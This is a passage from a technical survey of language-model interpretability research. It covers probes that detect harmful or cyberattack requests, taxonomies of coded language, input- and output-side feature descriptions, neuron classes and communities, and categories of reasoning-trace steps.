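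The result extends beyond harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares the two kinds of probe on many datasets and finds no consistent gain from adding SAE probes to a collection of ordinary ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that, in that study, SAE probes' apparent advantage on whole texts shrinks once the ordinary probe can also learn which tokens to attend to. This casts doubt on the advantage that Gallifant and colleagues reported for SAE probes over a last-token probe, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also differ in their data, feature selection and classifiers.

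Readable categories are unnecessary if the aim is only to flag harmful prompts, and they can reduce accuracy. A linear probe uses a single direction, and researchers name it after the labels in its training data. The name "harmful intent" therefore describes what they wanted the probe to detect, not which properties of the prompt it relies on.

Readable features are more useful for checking whether a classifier has learned the wrong thing. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that their harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They removed these differences before the main comparison, which may have helped the linear probe as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can also find such flaws. Marks thinks the case for readable features is stronger when a person can read them and exclude those that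 shouldn't affect the decision. This could help when nobody has the labelled examples needed to train the classifier to ignore an unwanted cue.

### Probes on a deployed model

Google has put probes that detect misuse into public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. Intent matters especially here because attackers and defenders discuss the same things. The test data include harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known 2017 data breach happened.

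A basic linear probe scores every token and averages the scores:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation vector of token $j$ and $w$ contains the learned weights. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and ordinary tokens score −1. With ten ordinary tokens the average is 2, which counts as harmful, but with 990 it falls to −0.94 and no longer counts as harmful. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected avoids this dilution by computing a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeping the highest. It also passes the activations through a small neural network first, so it is no longer linear.

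The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the text. The attack conversations begin innocently, and their purpose becomes clear only over several turns.

| Classifier | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attack requests missed | Attack conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 63.32% |
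| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 13.51% |

The selected probe flags harmless security questions almost ten times as often as harmless coding prompts, so topic still influences a classifier that is supposed to detect intent. Topic also influences Flash, which flags harmless security questions even more often, so the problem isn't specific to probes. Kramár and colleagues also accepted some of these errors on purpose. When they set the threshold for flagging a prompt, they weighted a false alarm on everyday traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a security question.

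Flash is better at following a purpose through a conversation, but the probe costs over 10,000 times less to run because it reuses activations that Gemini computes anyway. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either alone, although these estimates are very uncertain.

The linear probe looks much worse here than in the study by Smith and colleagues, who used shorter prompts and mostly took the highest activation over the tokens rather than the average. Many of their harmless prompts also came from a collection of everyday instructions, which are easier to tell apart from harmful requests than harmless security questions are from harmful ones.

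### Topic, tone and intent

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had their agent search Gemma-2-2B for features for harmful prompts, mathematics and Python code. The agent compared each SAE feature's activations on the different groups of prompts, corrected for multiple comparisons, and dropped features with small effects. A language model then screened the remaining candidates for relevance. Four features for harmful prompts remained, one in layer 8 and three in layer 11. None remained in layer 0, where the agent found three features each for mathematics and code.

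Mathematical symbols and Python syntax are easy to recognise from individual tokens, so the difference between layers suggests that the four features respond to more than single words. But Marin-Llobet and Ferrando checked the features by comparing harmful prompts with random ones, and a feature that responds to crime as a topic or to an aggressive tone would pass that test. Comparing harmful prompts with harmless questions on the same topics, like those in the Gemini study, would be a much better check on whether any of the four tracks intent.

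Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a way to separate some of these properties. They start from the linguistic observation that the subject of a passage usually stays the same from one word to the next, while grammatical properties change quickly. A passage about photosynthesis is about plant biology throughout, but only some of its words are plural nouns.

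Their SAE reserves 20% of its features for properties that last and leaves the rest unconstrained. The lasting features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the others fill in what is missing. An extra term in the training objective encourages the lasting features to stay similar from one token to the next:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\left(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\right)}$$

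Here $z_t^{(i)}$ contains the lasting features at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The term is small when neighbouring tokens in one text have similar features and tokens from different texts don't. Without the comparison between texts, the SAE could make neighbouring tokens similar by using features that never change. The full objective adds the same term with the roles of the two tokens swapped.

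Bhalla and colleagues tested their SAE on exam questions. A probe could identify a question's subject, and which question a token came from, much more easily with their SAE than with others, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. The lasting features mostly carried the subject, while the others carried grammar. In Gemma 2 2B, the features' written labels scored the same on average as those of ordinary SAEs (0.83), so the usual label test would not have shown the improvement.

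In an Anthropic dataset, people chose the less harmful of two chatbot replies. Features more active in the rejected replies had labels such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions", but also "legal and formal language", "quotes and speech" and "transition words and phrases". The labels about style and form reflect a quirk of the dataset. When one reply was harmful and the other useless, people picked the useless one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence. The harmful replies were longer and contained more quotations. A classifier trained on these choices could learn to treat length and formality as signs of harm.

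This was a study of a dataset, not a test of a toxicity classifier, and it relied on people judging which labels looked relevant. Still, it supports the view that "harmful" is in practice a mixture of topic, style, and things unrelated to harm.

Separating lasting features from brief ones doesn't isolate intent either. A crime novel and a request for help with a crime can share a topic throughout. In "You're an idiot", the target of the insult depends on a single pronoun, the kind of detail that the lasting features are trained to ignore. A judgement about harm would need features from both groups and some way of relating them.

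### Linguistic categories in a detector's prompt

Linguistic categories can still help a model detect what moderators look for. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of coded language, which they define as indirect expressions used to hide a sensitive meaning. They started from linguistic theory and earlier taxonomies, then revised the scheme against real posts until it covered the examples. The final version has 11 main classes and 33 narrower ones. The classes are designed to describe how an expression conveys its meaning, not its topic or the writer's purpose.

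They put the taxonomy into the prompts of three language models and asked them to find coded expressions in 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts that two people had annotated. The comparison prompts contained either an older taxonomy or none. The table gives recall, the share of the annotated expressions that the model found, and precision, the share of the model's answers that were right.

| Model | Recall without taxonomy | Recall with new taxonomy | Precision without | Precision with |
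|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.3% | 62.3% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.8% | 66.0% | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53.4% | 58.9% | 68.3% | 71.3% |

Recall rose for every model, but it rose more than three times as much for GPT-5.4 as for Sonnet. Precision fell for both of those models, so some of the improvement came from flagging more expressions in general. The taxonomy also gave the best overall scores on 800 Chinese reviews, although nobody had adapted it to Chinese.

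The experiment changed the models' instructions and didn't examine their activations. The gains aren't evidence that the models have units matching the 11 classes, because a checklist can help even a person who has never thought in its categories. Coded language isn't necessarily harmful, so a moderator would still have to judge the purpose of each post.

The results do show that the choice of linguistic categories matters. Two of the four older taxonomies made all three models worse at deciding whether a post contained coded language than they were with no taxonomy in the prompt. Firoozfar and colleagues attribute this to incomplete coverage, since a model given a partial list may overlook expressions that the list leaves out.

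## Can parts be sorted by their effect on the output?

One SAE feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, so a describer that reads only those sentences will probably call it a business feature. When researchers amplify it, the model writes about war. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* to show that a description of only a feature's inputs, or only its effect on the output, is incomplete. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that this feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

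For behaviours such as declining a question, researchers care most about a unit's effect on the output, so it seems natural to sort units by that effect from the start.

### Two ways to read an effect

The cheaper method doesn't run the model at all. It multiplies the direction $v$ that a unit adds by the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives $w$, a score for every token:

$$w = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

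LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to describe the feature from the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

The other method amplifies the feature and records how the output changes. The researchers ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then ran it again with the feature held at a high value. They averaged the change in each token's score over all positions and showed the describer the tokens whose scores had risen or fallen most. This takes more computation than projection, which is a single multiplication, but it includes indirect effects. Later layers can transform what an early feature adds before it reaches the output, which may be why projection worked worse in early layers than in late ones.

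Both methods describe effects through the model's vocabulary, so they work poorly for units that no word expresses well, such as a feature that tracks position in the text.

### Each method wins on its own test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these methods with the usual one, in which the describer reads activating texts. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the studied model continued openings such as "I think" while the researchers amplified either the feature or one of two random ones. GPT-4o mini then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

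Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test. For neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, they passed 86% of the time, against 71% for projection and 74% for amplification. Projection and amplification, the output-side methods, did better on the output test. For a set of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, they passed 57% and 55% of the time, against 49% for activating texts. Even the higher scores on this test are modest, and the researchers describe the test as fairly noisy.

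Combining the evidence generally worked best. In Gemma-2, the combined descriptions improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. A little surprisingly, knowing a feature's effect helps to predict what activates it. Part of the gain on the input test may come from length, since a longer description gives Gemini more material for its sentences, and one strongly activating token can raise a sentence's score. The main exception was in Llama, where an input-side method that generated several descriptions of each neuron and kept the best one passed the input test 90% of the time.

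Output-side evidence also helped with features that seemed never to activate. The researchers sampled 1,850 of these "dead" features from Gemma-2-2B and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the features that read the model's main vector, but only 9% of those that read the feed-forward blocks. In most of the successful cases, a single token after the marker that opens a text was enough. Many features therefore looked dead only because the text collection lacked the right input, and a scheme based on activating texts would have had no category for them.

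### When the two ends differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the descriptions of 100 features that had passed both tests. The input-side and output-side descriptions were similar for 41%. For 23%, the output side was a more general version of the input side, and for another 23% the two combined into something new, as with business and war. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

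*From Input to Output* makes a similar comparison on a larger sample. Its agent described the input and output sides of 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. Both descriptions were reliable for 215 features, which the study sorted by how the two sides relate.

| Relation | Share | The feature activates on | Amplifying it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (same concept) | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
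| Shift (different but connected) | 63.7% | "tourism" | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break (no established connection) | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The third example would get a semantic category from its input and a dialect category, British English, from its output.

The percentages make the line between Equivalent and Shift look clearer than it is. The study counts as a Shift a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes". Those words seem about as close to legal citations as "mortar" is to construction materials. Someone using broader concepts would label more features Equivalent, so the 63.7% depends partly on how finely the researchers divide meanings. Two people rated the agent's explanations for 40 features and mostly agreed with its scores, but they were judging whether each explanation was good, not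 where to draw this line.

A steering test supports describing both what activates a feature and how it affects the output. Choosing features using the agent's descriptions gave results 23.2% better than no selection and 30.5% better than an earlier score based on output effects alone, averaged over stricter and looser choices. The output score therefore did slightly worse than no selection, although the study that proposed it had found that it identified good steering features. The new comparison covers only one layer of one small model, so it may be an exception.

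### Classes read from the weights

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sort neurons by the relation between input and output, and they need neither texts nor a describer. Most recent open models use gated neurons, which read the token's vector $x$ in two directions and write in a third. Each neuron adds

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

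Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the gate determines whether the neuron has much effect.

Suppose $w_{\text{in}}$ detects that "review" is a likely next word. If $w_{\text{out}}$ points in the same direction, the neuron makes "review" even more likely, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If it points in the opposite direction, the neuron removes some of the signal for "review", which they call depletion. When the gate detects something unrelated, such as whether the next word should be a verb, the effect also depends on that. Gerstner and Schütze count two directions as related if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

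This gives six classes. The table shows how many of the 352,256 neurons in the open model OLMo-7B fall into each.

| Class | Output compared with $w_{\text{in}}$ | Output compared with $w_{\text{gate}}$ | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Related | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Unrelated | 122,347 |
| Depletion | Opposite direction | Related | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite direction | Unrelated | 12,483 |
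| Proportional change | Unrelated | Related | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | 192,377 |

In all 12 models Gerstner and Schütze studied, neurons in the early-middle layers tend to strengthen what they detect, while those in the last layers lean towards removing it. They suggest that the earlier neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" after "Ireland", and the later ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. They haven't yet tested this by ablation.

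Gerstner and Schütze contrast their classes with the functional roles from the 2024 study of GPT-2 that also found alphabet neurons. Those roles depend almost entirely on a neuron's output direction. Prediction neurons promote a small set of tokens, suppression neurons suppress such a set, and partition neurons promote one set while suppressing another. Entropy neurons make the whole prediction more or less certain, and a few other neurons switch attention heads on or off. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found that 349,521 neurons, or 99.2%, had none of these roles.

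That figure depends on strict thresholds. Gerstner and Schütze fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 and set very high thresholds for prediction and suppression neurons so that the classes wouldn't overlap. Looser thresholds would leave fewer neurons out, though Gerstner and Schütze put the coverage of the original GPT-2 scheme at only 1% to 5%.

The new scheme classifies every neuron, but 55% of them are in the orthogonal output class, meaning that their output resembles neither of the two things they read. Some other neurons fall very near a class boundary. One promotes "these" when words like "today" are likely, apparently to produce "these days". It counts as conditional depletion because the cosine between its gate and its output has a magnitude of 0.4992. At 0.5001, it would have been plain depletion. Neither name suggests that the neuron promotes "these", but it is classed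 as depletion because it detects that "these" is missing and counteracts that.

These classes describe how a neuron transforms a signal, regardless of what the signal is about. A neuron could also have a topic label such as "months" or "refusal", and a study of hallucination or harm would still need that topic label.

### Finding neurons that work together

A neuron's effect can also depend on other neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to search the base version of Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They did not decide in advance what the groups should do.

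For each prompt, they took the model's favourite next token $\hat{y}$ and estimated how much each neuron contributed to it:

$$a_j = \left| h_j \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h_j} \right|$$

Here $h_j$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt's last token. The derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to that neuron, so the product approximates the effect of silencing the neuron. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. To check the score, they used it to rank neurons on arithmetic prompts. The top 40 in one layer included 17 of the 28 neurons an earlier study had linked to addition.

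They then built a graph with neurons as points, connecting two neurons if they appeared together in these lists at least eight standard deviations more often than chance would predict. For example, if two neurons are each on the list for 1% of the ten million prompts, they would share about 1,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. They would need to share about 1,250 to be connected.

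The researchers used a standard algorithm, Leiden community detection, to divide the graph into communities, which are groups with many strong connections inside them. The algorithm's resolution setting controls the size of the groups. Because no one setting suits every behaviour, they used six and pooled the results, keeping communities of up to 128 neurons.

Neurons that appear together don't necessarily do anything together, so each community had to pass three tests on new prompts. The tests use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

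$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

A community must pass three tests, which measure how far the model's prediction diverges from its normal one. Removing the community must produce a divergence of at least 0.7. Removing nearly all the feed-forward neurons in the community's layers must also produce a divergence of at least 0.7. Keeping the community and removing the other neurons in those layers must produce a divergence of no more than 0.2. Without the second test, almost any group would seem sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't need. In the last two tests, the researchers keep a few "always on" neurons, which are among the most influential on over 20% of prompts. A community can pass in only some of its layers.

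### Six neurons for "an"

One community helps the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. The part that Shilov and colleagues studied most closely has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama normally predicts "essential" with probability 0.75. Without these neurons, its top prediction is "crucial".

On 8,000 prompts that end in the article "an", removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. Keeping only the six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. The community is also specific to "an", since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the whole community passed the tests ended in that word.

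Removing all but the always-on neurons did less damage (3.15) than removing just the six. The other neurons in those layers may make words such as "crucial" more likely when the six aren't there to counteract them.

The six neurons largely duplicate one another. On 100 prompts, with only the community and the always-on neurons left in those layers, removing any one of the six barely changed the divergence, which stayed at 0.06 to 0.07. This was true even of the layer 14 neuron, which produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one kept. Removing that neuron and the one in layer 5 raised the divergence to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raised it to 2.20. A researcher who ablated these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them matters. This is a good reason to be careful with null results from single units, such as LinguaLens's weak effects from removing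 one feature.

In other communities, the remaining neurons compensate less when one is removed. Removing one neuron from a community of seven that copies a name from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

"Promotes vowel-initial words after 'an'" is both a functional category and a grammatical one. It might be imprecise, because English chooses between "a" and "an" by sound. Prompts where the natural next word is "hour" would help show whether the neurons follow sound or spelling.

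### How much of the model do the communities cover?

The communities explain 10.3% of held-out prompts. A prompt counts as explained if a community passes the tests in just one layer, even though other layers can still contribute in unexplained ways. Coverage falls to 8.7% if a community has to pass in at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% if it has to pass in at least twelve.

Some of this would happen by luck, because the researchers try thousands of communities and many combinations of layers. In a smaller experiment with a million prompts, they swapped neurons at random between communities, keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities explained about 3% of prompts and the real ones about 10%, so the real communities do much better than chance.

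For most prompts, the method finds no small group that works. Shilov and colleagues caution that it could have missed such groups, so small groups might explain more of the model than the coverage indicates.

### Eight classes, written by people

A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labeled 5,281 communities from one resolution setting according to what they do. For each community, it received up to 100 prompts with Llama's predictions before and after ablation, and had to base its choice of label on the difference between them. The labels are therefore output-side descriptions. GPT-5.6 chose from a scheme written by people, with 23 detailed labels in eight classes.

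| Class | Example of what a community does | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completes "each other" | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | Holds down the word "fraction" | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | Closes a parenthesis | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | Picks a vowel-initial word after "an" | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | Turns "arch" into "archives" | 6.0% | 8.0% |
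| Topic | Promotes football vocabulary | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Adds two numbers | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | Has no consistent effect | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Grammar makes up only 2.9% of the communities (about 150) but covers 15.3% of the explained prompts. On average, a grammar community covers about seven times as many prompts as one for a common phrase. This makes sense because "an" turns up in any kind of text, while a community for "each other" helps with only one expression. At this setting, however, all the communities together explain only 5.7% of held-out prompts, so those for grammar explain at most about 0.9%.

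The size of the grammar class also depends on how people defined it. A community that determines whether "of", "for" or "to" follows "demand" is classed under common phrases, along with completing "take into account". The latter is more clearly a phrase, but many linguists would call the former grammar, because it concerns which prepositions a word can take. Moving communities of that kind into grammar would change the class sizes in the table, even though Llama would be the same.

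GPT-5.6's instructions also included the rates of two labels in a hand review of 1,378 communities, and a warning that much higher rates would mean it was applying the definitions too loosely. This probably prevented some errors, but it makes GPT-5.6's rates for those labels less independent of the hand review. Shilov and colleagues treat the classes as an illustration and say that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

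Still, the researchers didn't set the algorithm to group neurons by grammar. They did add some prompts that end just before a determiner, preposition or pronoun in French, German, Spanish or Russian, but these made up only about 1% of the discovery data. A similar set in the held-out data may have somewhat raised grammar's share of the explained prompts.

The neurons in grammar communities are mostly in layers 18 and later, much later than LinguaLens placed morphology and basic syntax. The two results are compatible if the model detects grammatical properties in early layers and uses them to choose words in later ones. One of the communities for word form acts early, with nine neurons in layers 0 to 6 that detect the plural "-s". Without them, Llama treats "NGOs" in "Finally, some NGOs" as if it were singular, and its top prediction for the next word changes from "are" to "leaders".

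### Why is there no class for uncertainty or harm?

None of the 23 labels covers doubt, refusal or harm. GPT-5.6 couldn't add a label, so it would have had to put a community that makes Llama hedge under something like "fixed phrase" or "other". Any closed set of categories has this limit, even a functional one like this. But the researchers had reviewed many communities by hand, and would probably have added a label for a kind they kept seeing.

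The choice of text and model made such communities unlikely to turn up. Half of the main collection was educational web pages, and the rest was Wikipedia and mathematics. The additional prompts covered grammar, changes of language, computer code, quiz questions and memorised passages, but included no set of harmful requests. The quiz questions come closest to testing for hallucination, but each follows several answered questions. Such a document nearly always continues with an answer, so a guess is a good prediction even when the model hasn't learned the correct one. The base model is also unlikely to decline anything, because it has not been fine-tuned.

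testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the same concern about recent work on neurons in general. One of the original aims of interpretability was to explain harmful behaviour that appears in unexpected situations, and prompts drawn from ordinary text may contain few of those situations.

The restriction to one token position matters just as much. Shilov and colleagues measure and remove neurons only at the end of the prompt, and they look only at the next token. In the Gemma experiments, the model recognised a name at the name's last token, and attention heads at later positions carried the effect to the answer. The method would therefore miss a community that recognises names unless the prompt ended at the name. Even then it could miss the community, because the next word might be "was" for both famous and invented people. Recognising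 a harmful purpose may likewise draw on several parts of a request, long before the model has to decide how to reply.

The older functional roles did include something close to uncertainty, since entropy neurons adjust how certain a prediction is. Gerstner and Schütze found two such neurons in OLMo-7B. But being unsure of the next word is different from not knowing a fact, because many words can follow "The weather today is" even when the speaker knows the weather.

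Other evidence suggests that models have neurons relevant to harm. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The lack of a harm class in the community study is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no units for harm.

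A better search would run the same procedure on a chat model, with prompts that end where the reply begins. The prompts could ask about real and invented people, and pair harmful requests with harmless questions on the same topics. If the model needed the same community to decline both questions about invented people and harmful requests, "refusal" would be a better category for that community than "unknown" or "harmful".

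### The return to single neurons

The community study is part of a wider return to neurons in 2026, after several years in which many researchers preferred SAE features. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so explanations built from neurons needn't be longer than those built from features. In the autumn, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellows programme argued that single neurons are more readable than most of the field had thought.

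Part of that argument depends on looking at outputs. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to respond to unrelated texts. In many of those texts, the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it considered only the words before each activation. Cammarata estimates that 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

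Tigges and colleagues sort each neuron's activity by the computations it takes part in, tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They also found that strong activations matter far more than weak ones. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert blocks of one Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Their written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, but this was an easy test because the comparison passages were random. As inneratom-ai points out, all their sparsity figures come from a single model.

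A neuron can be readable without the model depending on it, as the six neurons for "an" show. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. For both grammar and facts, a category based on effects may fit a group of neurons better than any single neuron in it.

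## Can a model draw up the whole scheme?

When GPT-5.6 labelled the neuron communities in Llama, it had to choose from 23 labels that people had written. Reasoning models are a good case for studying what happens without such a list. Before answering, these models write out their working in a long text called a reasoning trace, and researchers had no established taxonomy for its steps. Some had drawn up short lists by hand, including one with four behaviours (checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal), but a short list can easily miss other behaviours.

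### Ten kinds of sentence

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models 12,102 exam questions on many subjects and collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning. They averaged the activation vectors within each sentence and trained SAEs on the averages. SAEs usually have thousands of features, but these had between 5 and 50, and at most three could be active on a sentence. With so few features, each must capture a broad difference between sentences, so the SAE works much like a clustering method that lets a sentence belong to up to three groups.

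For each group, OpenAI's o4-mini read the 100 strongest examples and 100 random ones, then wrote a title and a description. To decide how many groups to use, Venhoff and colleagues tried ten different numbers at six layers of each model and had GPT-4.1-mini score the results for consistency, completeness and independence. Consistency is how accurately the judge can use a description to pick out a group's sentences. Completeness is how well the sentences fit their assigned groups. Independence is the share of pairs of groups that the judge considers clearly different. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so if five pairs were near-duplicates, independence would be 40/45, or 0.89.

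The average of the three scores kept rising with the number of categories, but the gains slowed at around 10 to 20. Venhoff and colleagues settled on 5 to 15 categories for each model. This is a sensible compromise, though the same scores could also justify 30 for someone who wanted finer distinctions. The table shows the final list for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, an open reasoning model.

| Category | Example |
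|---|---|
| Stating Background Knowledge | A fact about an enzyme that breaks down collagen |
| Conceptual Elaboration | An account of how self-interest can weaken social cohesion |
| Recalling Standard Equations | A general formula for heat transfer |
| Listing Given Data | "The cash price of the motorcycle is $275." |
| Outline Headings | "War and Security Studies:" |
| Stepwise Analysis | A sentence that begins "Let's break down the question" |
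| Performing Calculation Steps | "Now, perform the multiplication:" |
| Calculation Steps | A line of arithmetic with the numbers filled in |
| Issue Spotting | Whether a city can sue a chef for damages |
| Conclusion Statements | A sentence that begins "Therefore, the percentage" |

A linguist would recognise much of this list. Headings and "therefore" belong to the study of discourse, and asserting a fact or announcing a plan is a speech act. "Issue Spotting" is different because it covers legal questions, and it probably reflects the subjects in the exam. The two calculation categories have nearly the same title, but one is mostly for announcing a calculation and the other is for carrying it out. The list has no category for checking or backtracking, which were both on the earlier hand-written list. Some of the other models have a closer category, such as "Metacognitive Self-Prompts".

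The describer, o4-mini, also shaped the list. A person labelled a 15-category version for the same model without seeing o4-mini's labels. The two sets of labels fully agreed on eight categories, partly agreed on six and disagreed on one. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject ("Calculate physical properties") and o4-mini the operation ("Applying Known Formulas"). Venhoff and colleagues treat this as an advantage of o4-mini. But they prompted it for the "cognitive function" of the sentences, so it would probably have named an operation even if the group had formed around physics. The prompt can also include five example categories, which may be why many descriptions exclude hypotheses and expressions of uncertainty, although the list has no category for either.

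The 15 categories changed little when Venhoff and colleagues retrained the SAE with new random seeds. On average, 93% of the features had a match in another run, compared with about 30% for some large SAEs. But they also report that the directions within their SAEs tended to be nearly parallel, which would make it easier for two features to count as a match.

### Steering with the categories

Venhoff and colleagues wanted the categories mainly to find out what a reasoning model has learned that its base model lacks. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer with occasional help. Wherever the two models would produce different next tokens, the SAE identifies the most active category in the reasoning model's activations, and the researchers add that category's vector to the base model's activations. They had trained these vectors, along with a small network that sets their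 strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token.

They measured how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closes:

$$R = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

On school mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the Open-Reasoner-Zero model 97.2%. The hybrid therefore closed 26.0 points of the 27.7-point gap between the other two models, or about 94%. On a harder set of problems, it closed 60% of the gap.

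Across three benchmarks, hybrids closed an average of about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. They closed an average of about 8% for four models trained to imitate another model's traces. (The paper's headline figure of 11% seems to include a fifth model that had both kinds of training.) Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while imitation also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply capture the imitating models less well.

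The controls show that both the vectors and the choice between them matter. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, choosing a category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

This is weaker evidence for the ten or so categories themselves. Each vector was fitted to the tokens that the SAE had assigned to its category, so mixing up the vectors would probably hurt performance with any reasonable set of categories, even one written by a mathematics teacher. A better test would train vectors on a teacher's categories and compare the results. The benchmark counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the vector for "Listing Given Data" makes a model list data. The SAE also learned from averages over sentences but assigns categories from single tokens, where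 its features may respond to something else.

### Finding directions before naming them

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a larger SAE, with 2,048 features, and didn't try to name them all. Their method, RISE, splits a trace into steps at line breaks and trains the SAE on the activation at each break. They applied it to a small reasoning model's answers to 500 mathematics problems.

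The SAE had no labels to learn from, but the researchers needed labels to find anything in it. They had GPT-5 sort the steps into reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) and everything else. They then averaged the features that were active mainly on reflection steps to get a direction $w$. During a new answer, they removed that direction from the activation at each step:

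$$h' = h - w(w^\top h)$$

On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, removing the component reduced the number of reflection steps from 90.5 to 73.6, and doubling it raised the number to 131.0. The SAE evidently contains directions that affect reflection, although people had supplied the category.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a behaviour that would be hard to define by particular words. They searched for features that make the model's next-token predictions more certain, and called the best ones confidence vectors. Steering with these cut reflection steps to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, but the model gave one more wrong answer in 30. Steps began with "Wait" and "Alternatively" less often.

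They chose certainty as the goal before they searched, although they present this as discovering a new behaviour. The confidence features also lay partly in the same region as the reflection and backtracking features, so "confidence" may largely mean less reflection and backtracking. In the visualisation, the features most active on the remaining steps were widely scattered. RISE doesn't subdivide those steps, so it provides useful directions but not a full scheme.

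### Schemes built from text alone

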